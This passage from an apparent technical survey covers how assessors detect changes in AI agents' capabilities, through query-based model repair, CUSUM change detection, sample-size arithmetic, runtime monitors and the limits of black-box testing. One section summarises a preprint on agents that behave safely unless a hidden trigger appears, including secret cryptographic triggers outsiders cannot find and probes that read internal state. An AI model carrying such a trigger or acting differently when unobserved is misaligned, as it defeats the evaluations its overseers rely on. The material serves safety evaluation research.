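Users therefore have little reason to accept an incomplete answer for simulated agents of this size. Using fewer queries, as DAAISy does, matters more when queries are slow or expensive, such as when someone has to carry a real robot back to its starting place each time. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much drift makes it better to start again, and a user who doesn't yet know the drift couldn't apply such a rule directly. The number of entries DAAISy marks in its first stage might serve as a rough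 guide.

The biggest weakness of the experiments is that the changes were random. Nayyar and colleagues' published code generates the old descriptions by altering entries of the benchmark, so the changes don't come from real updates or broken parts. Real changes probably come in clusters. All five of the rover's changes, for example, concern its battery and a single command. If that command appears in the record, one step may reveal nearly all the changes, but if it doesn't, the software may miss the whole update. Averages over scattered changes give little idea of how often either outcome would happen.

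### What the guarantee covers

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the new description agrees with every recorded step and every answer the agent gave. They also argue that, however much the agent has drifted, some finite set of observations would produce a completely correct description. A user cannot tell whether the observations she collected are such a set.

The proof requires a deterministic agent and a fully observable setting. It also requires all observations to come from the same version of the agent, so the agent must stop changing before the assessment begins. An agent that keeps learning during the tests could give answers that no single description fits.

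DAAISy needs an old description of the agent, but that description need not ever have been correct. An entry that was always wrong has the same effect as one that became outdated, and in the experiments the "old" descriptions had never been true of any agent. However, the more errors the description contains, the more contradictions the recorded steps must reveal.

The software easily handles new and discontinued commands by giving a new command empty entries and deleting those of a discontinued one. But the vocabulary of predicates has to stay the same. If an update makes the robot depend on the cafe's wireless network and no predicate covers the network, no combination of entries will describe the robot correctly.

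### Knowing when to reassess

The poster lists software updates, new deployments and adaptation to users as occasions to assess an agent. But users don't always hear about updates, and they get no notice when a gripper wears down. The paper does not explain how anyone would tell when a reassessment is due.

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, propose a way to detect changes using only records of behaviour. They write each run as a string with one symbol per state. The distance between two runs is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. At the kitchen door with the shelf, the old run has two states because the robot holds the tray while the door is shut and then while it is open. The new run has two more states in between, so the distance is 2. If recent runs are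 further from the older runs than the older runs are from each other, something has probably changed. In tests with artificial drift, measures of this kind distinguished changed environments from unchanged ones.

The alarm would respond to some lost abilities that a list of successful steps does not show, because a detour changes the string. It does not identify which condition changed. It also depends on the agent choosing its actions by the same rule as before. A planner update could make the robot take a different route without changing what it can do, and the distance would still rise. If the robot never has a reason to take a tray through the kitchen door, losing that ability would not change any string.

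Karia and colleagues' self-assessing agent, which also handles chance outcomes, looks for changes by checking each step against its current description. It relearns only the parts that the step contradicts. After repeated failures it explores at random, which can uncover a lost ability without optimal planning.

### When each test has a price

DAAISy counts queries but treats them all as equally demanding. Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, examine when a test is worth running. They start from the fact that several different missing preconditions can explain the same failure, so a user who accepts the first plausible correction may run into another failure.

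One simulation used 24 devices, each with two stages that work only under certain combinations of four switches. Each controller began with a wrong rule for each stage, and after six observations per stage, several corrected rules could still fit. The language model GPT-6 Astra proposed one of them. One controller gave that rule all the weight, while a second gave it half and divided the rest equally among all the rules that fitted. Without any tests, the second controller's costs were 2.14 per cent lower.

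In one recorded case, the controller could pay 8 for a backup that was sure to work, or first pay 1 to test a setting of the second stage. It put the chance that the setting would work at 0.278. Success would reduce the expected cost of the task to 3.41, and failure would leave it at 8. The test was therefore worth

0.278 × (8 − 3.41) − 1 ≈ 0.28,

so the controller bought it. The setting worked, and the total came to 4.25. A controller that gave every fitting rule the same weight took the same route without a test and paid only 3.25.

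Tests were less worthwhile once resetting and preparing the device were counted as part of testing. The benefit could disappear for a single task but return when the same device had many tasks ahead of it. Ordinary work was also informative. A controller that used equal weights and learned only from its normal runs did better overall than one that favoured the language model's rule and ran tests.

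These devices are tiny and deterministic, and the results varied with how the controller weighted the rules, so the percentages don't apply to a cafe robot. The comparison is still useful for planning a reassessment because it weighs the value of a test against what the agent's next few jobs would reveal without one. Unlike DAAISy's descriptions, Hwang and Won's rules can also contain "or".

Other researchers correct descriptions without questioning the agent. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) looks for a set of small edits that repair a faulty description, using two sets of plans, positive and negative. Plans that fail in reality provide the evidence of lost abilities that DAAISy's recorded steps lack, but someone must have tried those plans.

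## Telling a real change from chance

DAAISy can rely on a single contradicted prediction only because it assumes outcomes are certain. When outcomes vary by chance, the contradiction may just be bad luck. A cafe robot that picks up an item seven times in ten will fail three times in a row about once every 50 picks, even if nothing about it has changed. At 20 picks a day, staff would see such a streak every two or three days. If the gripper wears down and only half the picks succeed, the streaks come about once every 14 picks, but staff can't tell from a single streak whether the gripper has worn down.

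An outcome that the description doesn't list can occur even if the robot's abilities haven't changed. Suppose the robot drops a bowl, and the description of pick-item doesn't include dropped bowls. The description may have been incomplete from the start, since 50 attempts will probably miss an outcome that happens once in 100.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the staff want to know whether the success rate has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size if it has happened. Statisticians call these the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of runs is roughly

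n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains the normal approximation behind formulas of this kind. The staff need about 44 runs here, or 35 if they test only for a fall.

But this assumes that the old rate is known exactly. If the staff have to estimate both rates, they need about 93 runs from before the change and 93 from after it. (*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, gives 95.) With 50 runs on each side, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 53 per cent. The QACE assessment of the cafe robot had a rough minimum of 50 runs per capability, so a user who repeated the assessment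 later and compared the two sets of results would miss nearly half of all falls this large.

Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 takes about 680 runs even if the old rate is known, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The cafe would need 34 days to collect them, and the gripper could wear further in that time. The fall still matters for longer jobs, because the chance of clearing three plates with one attempt each drops from 34 to 27 per cent.

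Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers can typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene between trials and large policies are slow to run.

### Why repeated checking raises false alarms

The 5 per cent figure applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. Staff who worry about a robot will check more than once, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm, although the checks overlap because each includes the earlier data. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the probability of at least one false alarm rises from 5 per cent with one check to 14 per cent with five equally spaced checks, 37 per cent with 100 and 53 per cent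 with 1,000. So if staff test all the data collected so far every evening for 100 days, they have more than a one in three chance of wrongly concluding that an unchanged robot has changed.

If the number of checks is fixed beforehand, a stricter threshold for each one can keep repeated checking from raising the false-alarm rate. The statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten checks raise the rate to nearly 20 per cent in one scenario, and that a threshold of 1.07 per cent for each check brings it back to 5 per cent. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he also wanted trial plans to specify the number and timing of the checks.

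Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, lets an evaluator check the results after each trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough, up to a maximum number of trials set in advance. It keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level and needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best earlier methods. If two success rates are too close to tell apart, the result is inconclusive. However, STEP compares two policies by running both, and the staff can no longer run the robot as it was before its gripper wore down, so they would have to use stored results for the old robot. STEP also assumes that neither success rate changes during the comparison.

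### A running score for detecting change

A robot in daily use has no natural end to its trial, and nobody knows when a change might happen. Sequential change detection deals with this case. Its best-known method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a score that rises with evidence of a change, falls with evidence against one, and never drops below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

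Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)))

where f₀(xₙ) is the probability of the latest result if nothing has changed and f₁(xₙ) is its probability after the change. For a fall from 0.70 to 0.50, a success contributes log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34 and a failure log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. These are close to a ratio of −2 to 3, so the cafe staff could keep the score by hand. They add 3 for a failed pick, subtract 2 for a successful one, and never go below 0. Two failures, a success and another failure would take the score to 3, 6, 4 and 7.

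If the robot hasn't changed, the score falls by half a point per pick on average and stays near zero. If the gripper is worn, the score rises by half a point per pick. The staff reassess the robot when the score reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Average picks between false alarms | Average picks to detect a fall to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 160 | about 22 |
| 25 | about 1,100 | about 41 |
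| 35 | about 6,700 | about 61 |

Raising the threshold by 10 adds about 20 picks to the delay but makes false alarms six or seven times rarer. At 20 picks a day, a threshold of 25 gives a false alarm about every eight weeks and a warning about two days after the gripper fails. These delays assume the score is zero when the change happens.

Xie and colleagues give an example of a much subtler change, in which an average shifts by one-tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2 on their scale, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112. They contrast CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which tests each observation or batch separately and so doesn't combine evidence that builds up slowly. If the probabilities before and after the change are known, a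 slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate.

In the cafe, these rates are unknown. If the estimate of 0.7 comes from 50 attempts, the true rate could easily have been 0.6 from the start. The scoring rule with a threshold of 25 would then raise a false alarm about every 120 picks instead of every 1,100. More runs in the first assessment are therefore worthwhile if someone intends to monitor the robot afterwards.

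The user also has to guess the size of the change. When false alarms are rare, the delay in detecting a change is roughly the logarithm of the number of picks between false alarms, divided by the average evidence from each pick. This evidence is 0.087 for a fall to 0.50 and 0.006 for a fall to 0.65, so the smaller fall takes about 15 times as long to detect, even with a score designed for it.

Keeping a separate score for each capability multiplies the false alarms. Four capabilities used equally often would produce four times as many as one. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) analyses this problem for several streams of successes and failures, only one of which changes.

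An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a change. To tell whether the cause is a worn gripper or a new set of heavier bowls, the staff need controlled tests, such as having the robot pick up the old bowls again.

### How much old data to keep

More runs make an estimate less noisy, but old runs may not reflect what the robot can do now. Suppose the staff have 200 picks from before the wear, with a success rate of 0.7, and 50 from after it, with a rate of 0.5. Pooling all 250 gives an estimate of 0.66 with a margin of 0.06, which looks precise but excludes the robot's current rate. The last 50 picks alone give 0.5 with a wider margin of 0.14.

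With gradual wear there is no clean break at which to discard data. If the success rate falls by d with each pick, the average over the last w picks is out of date by about d × w/2, while its random error is about √(p(1 − p)/w). The first grows with w and the second shrinks. The total squared error is smallest when

w = (2p(1 − p)/d²)^(1/3)

If the success rate falls by 0.2 over 1,000 picks and is now around 0.6, the best window is about 230 picks and the typical error is 4 percentage points. If the gripper wears ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 50 picks, and the typical error rises to 9 points even with that window.

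A change can also be missed if the estimate of the old rate keeps updating after the change. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) used CUSUM in a group of robots that estimate a proportion in their surroundings. After a change, new observations pulled the robots' estimate of the "before" rate towards the new rate, and the score stopped rising. A long history before the change reduced this effect somewhat, because each new observation then moved the estimate less. Staff can avoid this by fixing the old rate at its value from the last full assessment, although any error in that value then stays in the score.

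### An agent that repairs its own model

In their ICAPS 2024 paper, Karia and colleagues present Continual Learning and Planning (CLaP), a method that detects changes and runs tests to investigate them. Their running example is a warehouse robot whose gripper becomes slippery, or the corridors it uses get blocked, without notice.

The agent starts with the names of its actions, a set of predicates and a simulator, and learns a PPDDL description of what its actions do. It computes a policy from the description, carries out one action at a time, and compares each result with the outcomes the description lists for that action.

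If an action's result matches none of the outcomes the agent's description allows, the agent marks the predicates involved as unreliable. For example, if the description requires an empty hand for picking up a box but the robot picks up a second box while holding one, the precondition must be wrong. The agent then searches for a policy that distinguishes the remaining candidate descriptions, as QACE does. If another contradiction appears during this investigation, the agent marks those predicates as unreliable too and changes its tests. It then corrects the description and computes a new policy for its task. In the main experiments, the agent used 100 samples for each investigation.

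Sometimes the agent cannot solve its task even though there is no contradiction to investigate. If its description includes no way to reach the goal, or the agent has failed more than ten times, it takes random walks of up to 40 steps until something unexpected happens.

Changes in probability need a different check, because every individual result is still on the list. The agent counts how often each outcome occurs. Once an action has more than 100 results, it applies Pearson's chi-square test,

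χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 120 picks give 60 successes where the description predicts 84. The successes contribute 24²/84 = 6.9 and the failures 24²/36 = 16, for a total of 22.9. The 5 per cent threshold with two outcomes is 3.84, so the agent discards the old probabilities and estimates new ones from its counts. (Karia and colleagues write that the test has 0 degrees of freedom. With two outcomes it would have one, so they may mean a software setting.)

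The agent repeats this test after every matching result, at the 5 per cent level and without correcting for repeated checks, so false alarms will accumulate. They do little harm to the agent's estimates, because each one replaces a good estimate with a slightly noisier one based on at least 100 results. But a user who received a notice each time would soon stop reading them.

### Tests of the method

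Karia and colleagues tested CLaP on four problems from planning competitions.

| Problem | Predicates | Actions | Task | CLaP compared with relearning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | 4 | 2 | Drive to a destination despite flat tyres | little difference |
| FirstResponders | 13 | 10 | Put out fires and treat victims | completed many more tasks |
| Elevators | 9 | 10 | Use lifts and collect coins | completed many more tasks |
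| Blocksworld | 5 | 4 | Stack blocks that may fall on the table | completed many more tasks |

Each problem had a series of five tasks, with 100,000 simulator steps per task, and the whole series was run ten times. Before each new task, the researchers picked one action at random and changed its preconditions or effects. The comparison agents were Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions lead to high rewards without describing their effects; Adaptive QACE, which relearns the entire description whenever it detects a contradiction; and an "Oracle" that always had the true rules.

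CLaP's policies became as good as the Oracle's in every task. In Elevators, one change made some actions usable only in states that took a very long time to reach. These actions were irrelevant to the task, but Adaptive QACE used up its budget trying to relearn them and did worse than Q-learning. CLaP avoided this because it relearns selectively.

A separate experiment changed only the probabilities. The agent could pull either of two levers to reach its goal. The levers worked with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in the first task, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. With 1,000 steps per task, CLaP reached the goal about 1,550 times and Adaptive QACE, which kept pulling the first lever, about 950 times. An agent that always chose the better lever would average 1,700. CLaP had to pull the failing lever more than 100 times before it could run its test, so about 80 of its missed goals were unavoidable.

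Changes are easier to detect in these experiments than they would be in a cafe, partly because a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is very large. The rules also changed only when a new task began, which is when the agent resets its counts, so the counts never mixed results from before and after a change. Without that reset, a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 would take roughly 150 more picks to show up in the totals if it came after 1,000 picks, and about 460 if it came after 10,000.

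The agent also learns only from what it does. If the second lever had improved to 0.9 while the first stayed at 0.8, the agent would have had no reason to try the second lever, so it would have missed the improvement.

### What a user would need from it

CLaP learns a description so that the agent can plan. To assess an agent for a user with CLaP, the assessor would have to take the learner's role, treat the agent's capabilities as the actions, and use the user's vocabulary.

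The assessor would also have to check capabilities that the current task doesn't involve. CLaP saves effort by leaving those parts of the description alone, but the cafe staff may need one of those capabilities tomorrow. In the experiments, the simulator was the agent's world, so every change appeared in it automatically. But a simulator built last year wouldn't show that a real robot's gripper has since worn down, so the assessor would have to run the tests on the robot itself, where 100 samples per investigation is a lot. Users would also want to see when an entry last changed and how many runs support it.

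Chance can also lead the method to record the wrong kind of change. Suppose an update leaves the cafe robot unable to pick up anything when the floor is wet, and the floor is wet 30 per cent of the time. The description already lists "nothing changes" as a possible outcome with probability 0.1, so a failed pick on a wet floor does not contradict it. The agent detects only that failures have become more frequent, so it raises the probability of "nothing changes" to 0.37 and lowers the probability of success to 0.49. The staff would conclude that the robot had become less reliable everywhere, although it works as well as before on a dry floor. To find the new precondition, the assessor would have to respond to the rise in failures by testing preconditions again, with the floor wet in some runs and dry in others.

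### Warnings between full assessments

Each pick gives the staff one result, success or failure, so they need dozens of picks to detect a change. The robot has much more information during each pick, which its designer can use to give earlier warnings. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, by Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2022), proposes a method called assumption-alignment tracking. The designer lists the assumptions that the robot's software depends on and writes a small program, called a checker, for each one.

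The test robot had to reach its charger in a simulated maze, using an overhead camera. One part of its software drew a map, another planned a path and a third drove the wheels. The mapping software's assumptions included that the camera image had little noise and that nothing else was the same colour as the robot or the charger. The driving software assumed that the robot moved straight and at the expected speed. Each checker reported true or false at every time step.

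When all the assumptions hold, the robot predicts its remaining time from its route. It allows 4 seconds for each straight segment, plus 1.2 times the distance divided by its top speed. With a top speed of 5 metres per second, a 200-metre route with 10 segments should take 40 + 48 = 88 seconds. When some assumptions fail, the robot finds the 15 moments in its past runs that most resemble the present one and checks how much longer than predicted those runs took. If most took twice as long as predicted, it expects about 176 seconds. It uses the spread among the 15 to estimate the probability of arriving before the deadline.

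Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying the camera noise, picture distortion, wheel bias and changes of speed. The more often the checkers detected a violation, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They built the predictor from two mazes and tested it on the other two, where it separated successful runs from failures much better than chance from the start. A predictor based only on progress so far was weaker early on but became good later, and combining the two worked best.

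For the cafe, a checker for grip strength could reveal wear within a few picks, long before the success rate showed it, and would give the staff some idea of the cause. However, the method requires access to the robot's software, so an outside assessor cannot add it to a black-box agent. It also takes a lot of work, as the checkers and predictor took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the software that controlled the robot. Subsets of the checkers did nearly as well as the full set after the first tenth of a run, and those for the sensors alone offered a good balance of accuracy and effort.

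A checker can only cover an assumption that the designer thought of and knew how to test. Gautam and colleagues left out a checker for the camera's position because it was too difficult. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that a capable agent in the real world may depend on a "staggeringly large" number of assumptions. They propose that the agent instead evaluate its own model of the task against a standard of competence. This requires no list of assumptions, but the model can also be out of date.

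Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, address that weakness with a fast statistical test that compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions. When the two diverge, the robot reassesses its chances of success and issues a new report. Conlon and colleagues tried this in a simulated delivery task.

Such reports can be very simple. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the robot runs 100 simulations of its task and converts the balance of good and bad results into one of five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". The user then reads, for example, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". This is easy to understand, but it leaves out the conditions the outcome depends on, so the user cannot tell from it what to do differently.

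### Monitors for learned robot policies

Recent monitoring research focuses on policies that robots learn from data, which have no list of assumptions to check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for inconsistent movements with one for lack of progress on the task. The combination needs no examples of failure, and in simulated and real experiments it allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than either kind of detector alone. Monitoring does not explain why a policy behaves as it does, so the paper adds a method that traces successes and failures to particular training demonstrations, which helps a developer more than a user.

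Most such monitors stay fixed after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) lets the monitor keep learning as the robot or its tasks change. The gains in simulation were modest, and before the first change the learning monitor did worse than a fixed one in four of five test suites. The evidence from real robots comes from 434 recorded runs, with no live tests. The paper also points out that when a monitor stops a run because it predicts failure, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed, so the monitor loses the result it would have learned from.

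These monitors produce alarms and probabilities of failure. Bramblett and colleagues produce readable descriptions with outcome probabilities, but do not track how an agent changes. CLaP comes closest to combining the two approaches, since it updates a PPDDL description when both chance and change affect outcomes. Software could translate that description into English, as the video-game study did. But Karia and colleagues evaluated CLaP only by how well the agent completed its own tasks. Neither they nor the monitoring studies give users an updated description that separates a new condition from a run of bad luck.

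## What testing from the outside cannot show

An assessor who can only watch an agent faces three limits, no matter how well the tests deal with chance and changing abilities. Some situations never come up in the tests. The tests can differ from real use in how often a situation occurs or in how the world responds to the agent's actions. Agents that behave alike in every test can still work differently inside.

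Suppose a cafe robot drops plates only when the floor is wet. An assessor might miss this because no test had a wet floor, or because the simulated wet floor was not slippery. The robot's behaviour on dry floors would not reveal the problem, even if an engineer could find it by reading the code that controls the wheels.

### Failures that the tests never trigger

If a robot fails in one situation in 1,000, then 1,000 independent tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing the failure. Passing every test therefore doesn't prove that the robot never fails, but it does put an upper limit on its likely failure rate. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. A single failure in the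 1,000 tests raises the limit from 0.3 to 0.47 per cent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

When a test finds no failures, the usual margin of error for a probability is no help because it comes out as zero. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying black-box policies, rejects such approximations as unsafe near 0 and 1 and uses Clopper and Pearson's exact interval. That interval assumes independent runs, so the method draws a new starting state and new noise for each one. Suppose an assessor instead runs the robot 50 times on each of 20 table layouts, and only the layout determines whether it fails. Those 1,000 runs provide no more information about the failure rate than 20 independent runs would, so the upper limit on that rate rises from 0.3 to 14 per cent.

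The limit on the failure rate also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. In the Arizona State methods, the software chooses a query because two candidate descriptions disagree about it, so the results put no limit on the failure rate during a normal lunch service. Searching for failures has the same drawback. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that such a search doesn't give a failure rate with a stated confidence, whether or not it finds a failure.

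After finding some failures, the assessor may want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests revealed four such kinds, the estimate is 0.4 per cent. However, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an older guarantee for comparison, which adds a margin of 16 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The paper proposes a different limit, which stays valid however often the assessor checks it.

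### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

In the February 2026 preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava calculates how wrong an assessor can be when tests and real use differ. He works at Johns Hopkins University and is not the Siddharth Srivastava of the Arizona State group.

He considers an agent that behaves exactly like a safe one unless its input contains a hidden trigger. The assessor sees only behaviour and tries to estimate the agent's risk, which is its average loss in real use on a scale from 0 to 1. In the cafe, the trigger could be a wet floor, and each dropped plate could count as a loss of 1.

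| Symbol | Meaning | Cafe example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of tests | 1,000 |
| ε | Highest probability that a test contains the trigger | 0.001 |
| δ | Lowest probability that a situation in real use contains it | 0.3 |
| L | Difference in average loss with and without the trigger | 1 |

If the assessor takes test situations as they come, then for either the safe agent or the unsafe one the expected error is at least

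(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test contains the trigger, so the two agents produce the same results. The assessor then has to give both the same estimate, although their risks differ by at least δL. The best single estimate is halfway between the two risks, which is off by at least δL/2 for each agent. The proof uses a looser argument that loses another factor of two, so the formula has a 4 instead of a 2.

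In the cafe example, the expected error is at least 6.8 percentage points after 100 tests and 2.8 after 1,000. If wet floors were as rare in use as in the tests, this minimum would be 0.009 points after 1,000 tests. A trigger does the most damage when it is common in use but so rare in tests that the assessor may never see it.

The bound doesn't apply to an assessor who thinks to test on wet floors. Another of the preprint's examples is a self-driving car that has rarely been in snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region, where the obvious remedy is to test the car in snow first. The bound matters for triggers that nobody has thought of. It also describes a worst case, and Srivastava acknowledges that it does not show that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

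### Tests chosen one at a time

An assessor who chooses each test in the light of earlier results might hope to track the trigger down. To rule this out, the preprint uses a random rule to scatter triggers over all possible inputs without any pattern. Each new test then has the same probability ε of hitting one, however cleverly the assessor chooses it. The expected error in the worst case is at least

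(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

This bound is far weaker. It no longer contains δ, because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in the tests. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, it never exceeds 0.00025 and falls to zero by the thousandth test. For any ε, it is at most L/(16m), which is about 0.0006 after 100 tests with L = 1.

For a robot that makes 20 picks a day, an error of 0.00025 means one unexpected failure every 200 days. That could matter if a failure injures someone, but it only weakly supports the abstract's claim that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such agents. The preprint adds a cryptographic assumption to get a large error for assessors who choose their tests. Under this assumption, triggers that depend on a secret can be common in use yet practically impossible for an outsider to find.

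### What access to the inside adds

The preprint also considers an assessor with a probe, a program that reads the agent's internal state and reports whether the trigger is active. Suppose the probe recognises 90 per cent of triggers and correctly clears 90 per cent of other inputs. Its quality, γ, is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If it flags 18 per cent of the inputs in real use, the preprint's correction for its mistakes gives

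(0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.1

so one input in ten contains the trigger. The assessor can learn this without waiting for the agent to fail.

This result assumes that someone has already built a working probe and knows its error rates, and that the trigger is either on or off. The assessor with the probe also gets samples from real use, which the outside assessors do not, and these samples may account for much of the advantage. Even with a perfect probe, the preprint's formula requires about 39,500 samples from real use and as many from testing to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. An outside assessor who could observe 738 independent runs in real use would get the same accuracy by averaging the losses.

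The formulas for combining the probe's reports with the losses also appear to be wrong. If the agent in the example always fails on the trigger and never otherwise, its true risk is 10 per cent. But the preprint's estimate settles at about 1.2 per cent, however many samples the assessor collects, even if triggers are equally common in all of them. The proof also still contains draft working, including a bound that is later withdrawn. The sample sizes therefore deserve little weight.

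An assessor with access to the agent's internals can still find a trigger that no test has set off, if they know what to look for. They can also answer questions that the agent's behaviour cannot, such as whether a robot checks for an empty arm or for the can when the cafe has only one can.

### Why query-based assessment can promise more

The agent interrogation algorithm provably finds an accurate description of a deterministic agent, often within a few hundred queries. This is consistent with the February bounds because the algorithm's assumptions exclude hidden triggers.

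| Assumption | Why the guarantee needs it | How it could fail in the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate vocabulary | The software tests only conditions that the predicates can express | No predicate records whether the floor is wet |
| Full observability | States that look the same must allow the same results | A screw in the gripper is loose, and no sensor detects it |
| Faithful simulator | A command must do in the test what it does in real use | The simulated wet floor is not slippery |

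If the vocabulary includes "the floor is wet", the software makes the floor wet in the simulator and tries the command, even if the floor is rarely wet in ordinary tests.

The guarantee also depends on the form of the description. The algorithm assumes that a command's conditions must all hold together, so if the cafe is described by 20 independent true-or-false facts, changing one fact at a time is enough and takes 20 tests. But those facts give 2^20, or about a million, possible states. If the robot refuses a command in just one of them, for no reason the description can express, an assessor would need about 500,000 tests on average to find that state.

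Now suppose the robot fails only when the floor is wet *and* the lights are off. If the software starts with a dry, lit room and changes one fact at a time, the robot still works after either change, so the software records that neither fact matters. To find the problem, it would have to change facts in pairs, and 20 facts form 190 pairs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) helps explain why a few well-chosen tests can provide more evidence than thousands of random ones. The preprint comes from the research lab of APIsec, a security vendor, and concerns tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models. Suppose an unsafe system fails a test 90 per cent of the time and a safe one fails it 10 per cent of the time. One clean result then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a test that the unsafe system fails 0.1 per cent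 of the time and the safe one 0.05 per cent. A distinguishing query for a deterministic agent is the extreme case, because the two candidates predict incompatible answers. However, it can only distinguish between candidates that the software has considered.

### Telling mistakes from impossible tasks

A failed test may reveal nothing about the agent if the task was impossible. If pallets block every route to the storeroom, no robot could deliver a crate there. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a program designed to distinguish failures caused by an agent's mistakes from failures on tasks that no agent could do.

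AIProbe generates varied tests by dividing the range of each adjustable feature, such as room size or obstacle position, into equal intervals and taking values from every interval. This technique, Latin hypercube sampling, spreads the tests more evenly than ordinary random choice. A search program independent of the agent then looks for a sequence of actions available to the agent that safely completes each task in the simulator. If the search succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the search finds no solution, AIProbe classifies the task as impossible.

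The researchers generated 10,000 tests at a time. They ran both the original agents and versions with deliberate defects, such as missing information about the state.

| Test problem | Possible tasks | Tasks judged impossible | Mistakes by the original agent | Mistakes with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Three agents moving to three landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
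| Flappy Bird, a video game | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

The lava grid is the strongest evidence for the method. The original agent completed only 32 per cent of the tasks because the rest were impossible. Without information about the lava, the agent failed another 2,138 tasks that it could have completed.

In the aircraft problem, agents with defects made fewer mistakes because they flew faster and avoided some collisions. The paper's failure counts for the original aircraft agent are inconsistent, about 54 in one table and 483 in another, so the counts are only a rough guide.

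AIProbe, a testing program by Mehta and colleagues, found more distinct failures than two earlier programs in four of five problems. In the fifth, the lava grid, the earlier program CureFuzz found about 30 times as many as AIProbe, though CureFuzz could run far more tests. The choice of tests also affects how often an agent fails. When the language model GPT-4o wrote tests to make the aircraft agent fail, the agent failed about 4,890 times in 10,000, compared with 483 for AIProbe's tests. Neither figure estimates how often the agent would fail in normal flight.

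AIProbe is more reliable when it attributes a failure to the agent than when it attributes one to the task. Finding a working plan proves that the task was possible in the simulator, but a search can miss a plan that exists. In one comparison on Flappy Bird, with 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search judged 817 tasks impossible, while a breadth-first search, which tries every option in order, judged only 20 impossible. Both ran out of time on most tasks. AIProbe's search also needs the same actions to produce the same result every time, so the researchers could not use it to determine whether the agent or the task was at fault in the failures of a walking robot whose simulated physics varied slightly between runs. Because the search and the agent both run in the simulator, an error in the simulator can make an impossible task look possible.

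### When the simulator is wrong

Tests in a simulator can overstate how well a system works in the real world. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five control systems on a low-cost robot arm and on a simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings, using the same 45 arrangements of objects. All five did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 56 per cent of simulated runs but only 24 per cent of real ones.

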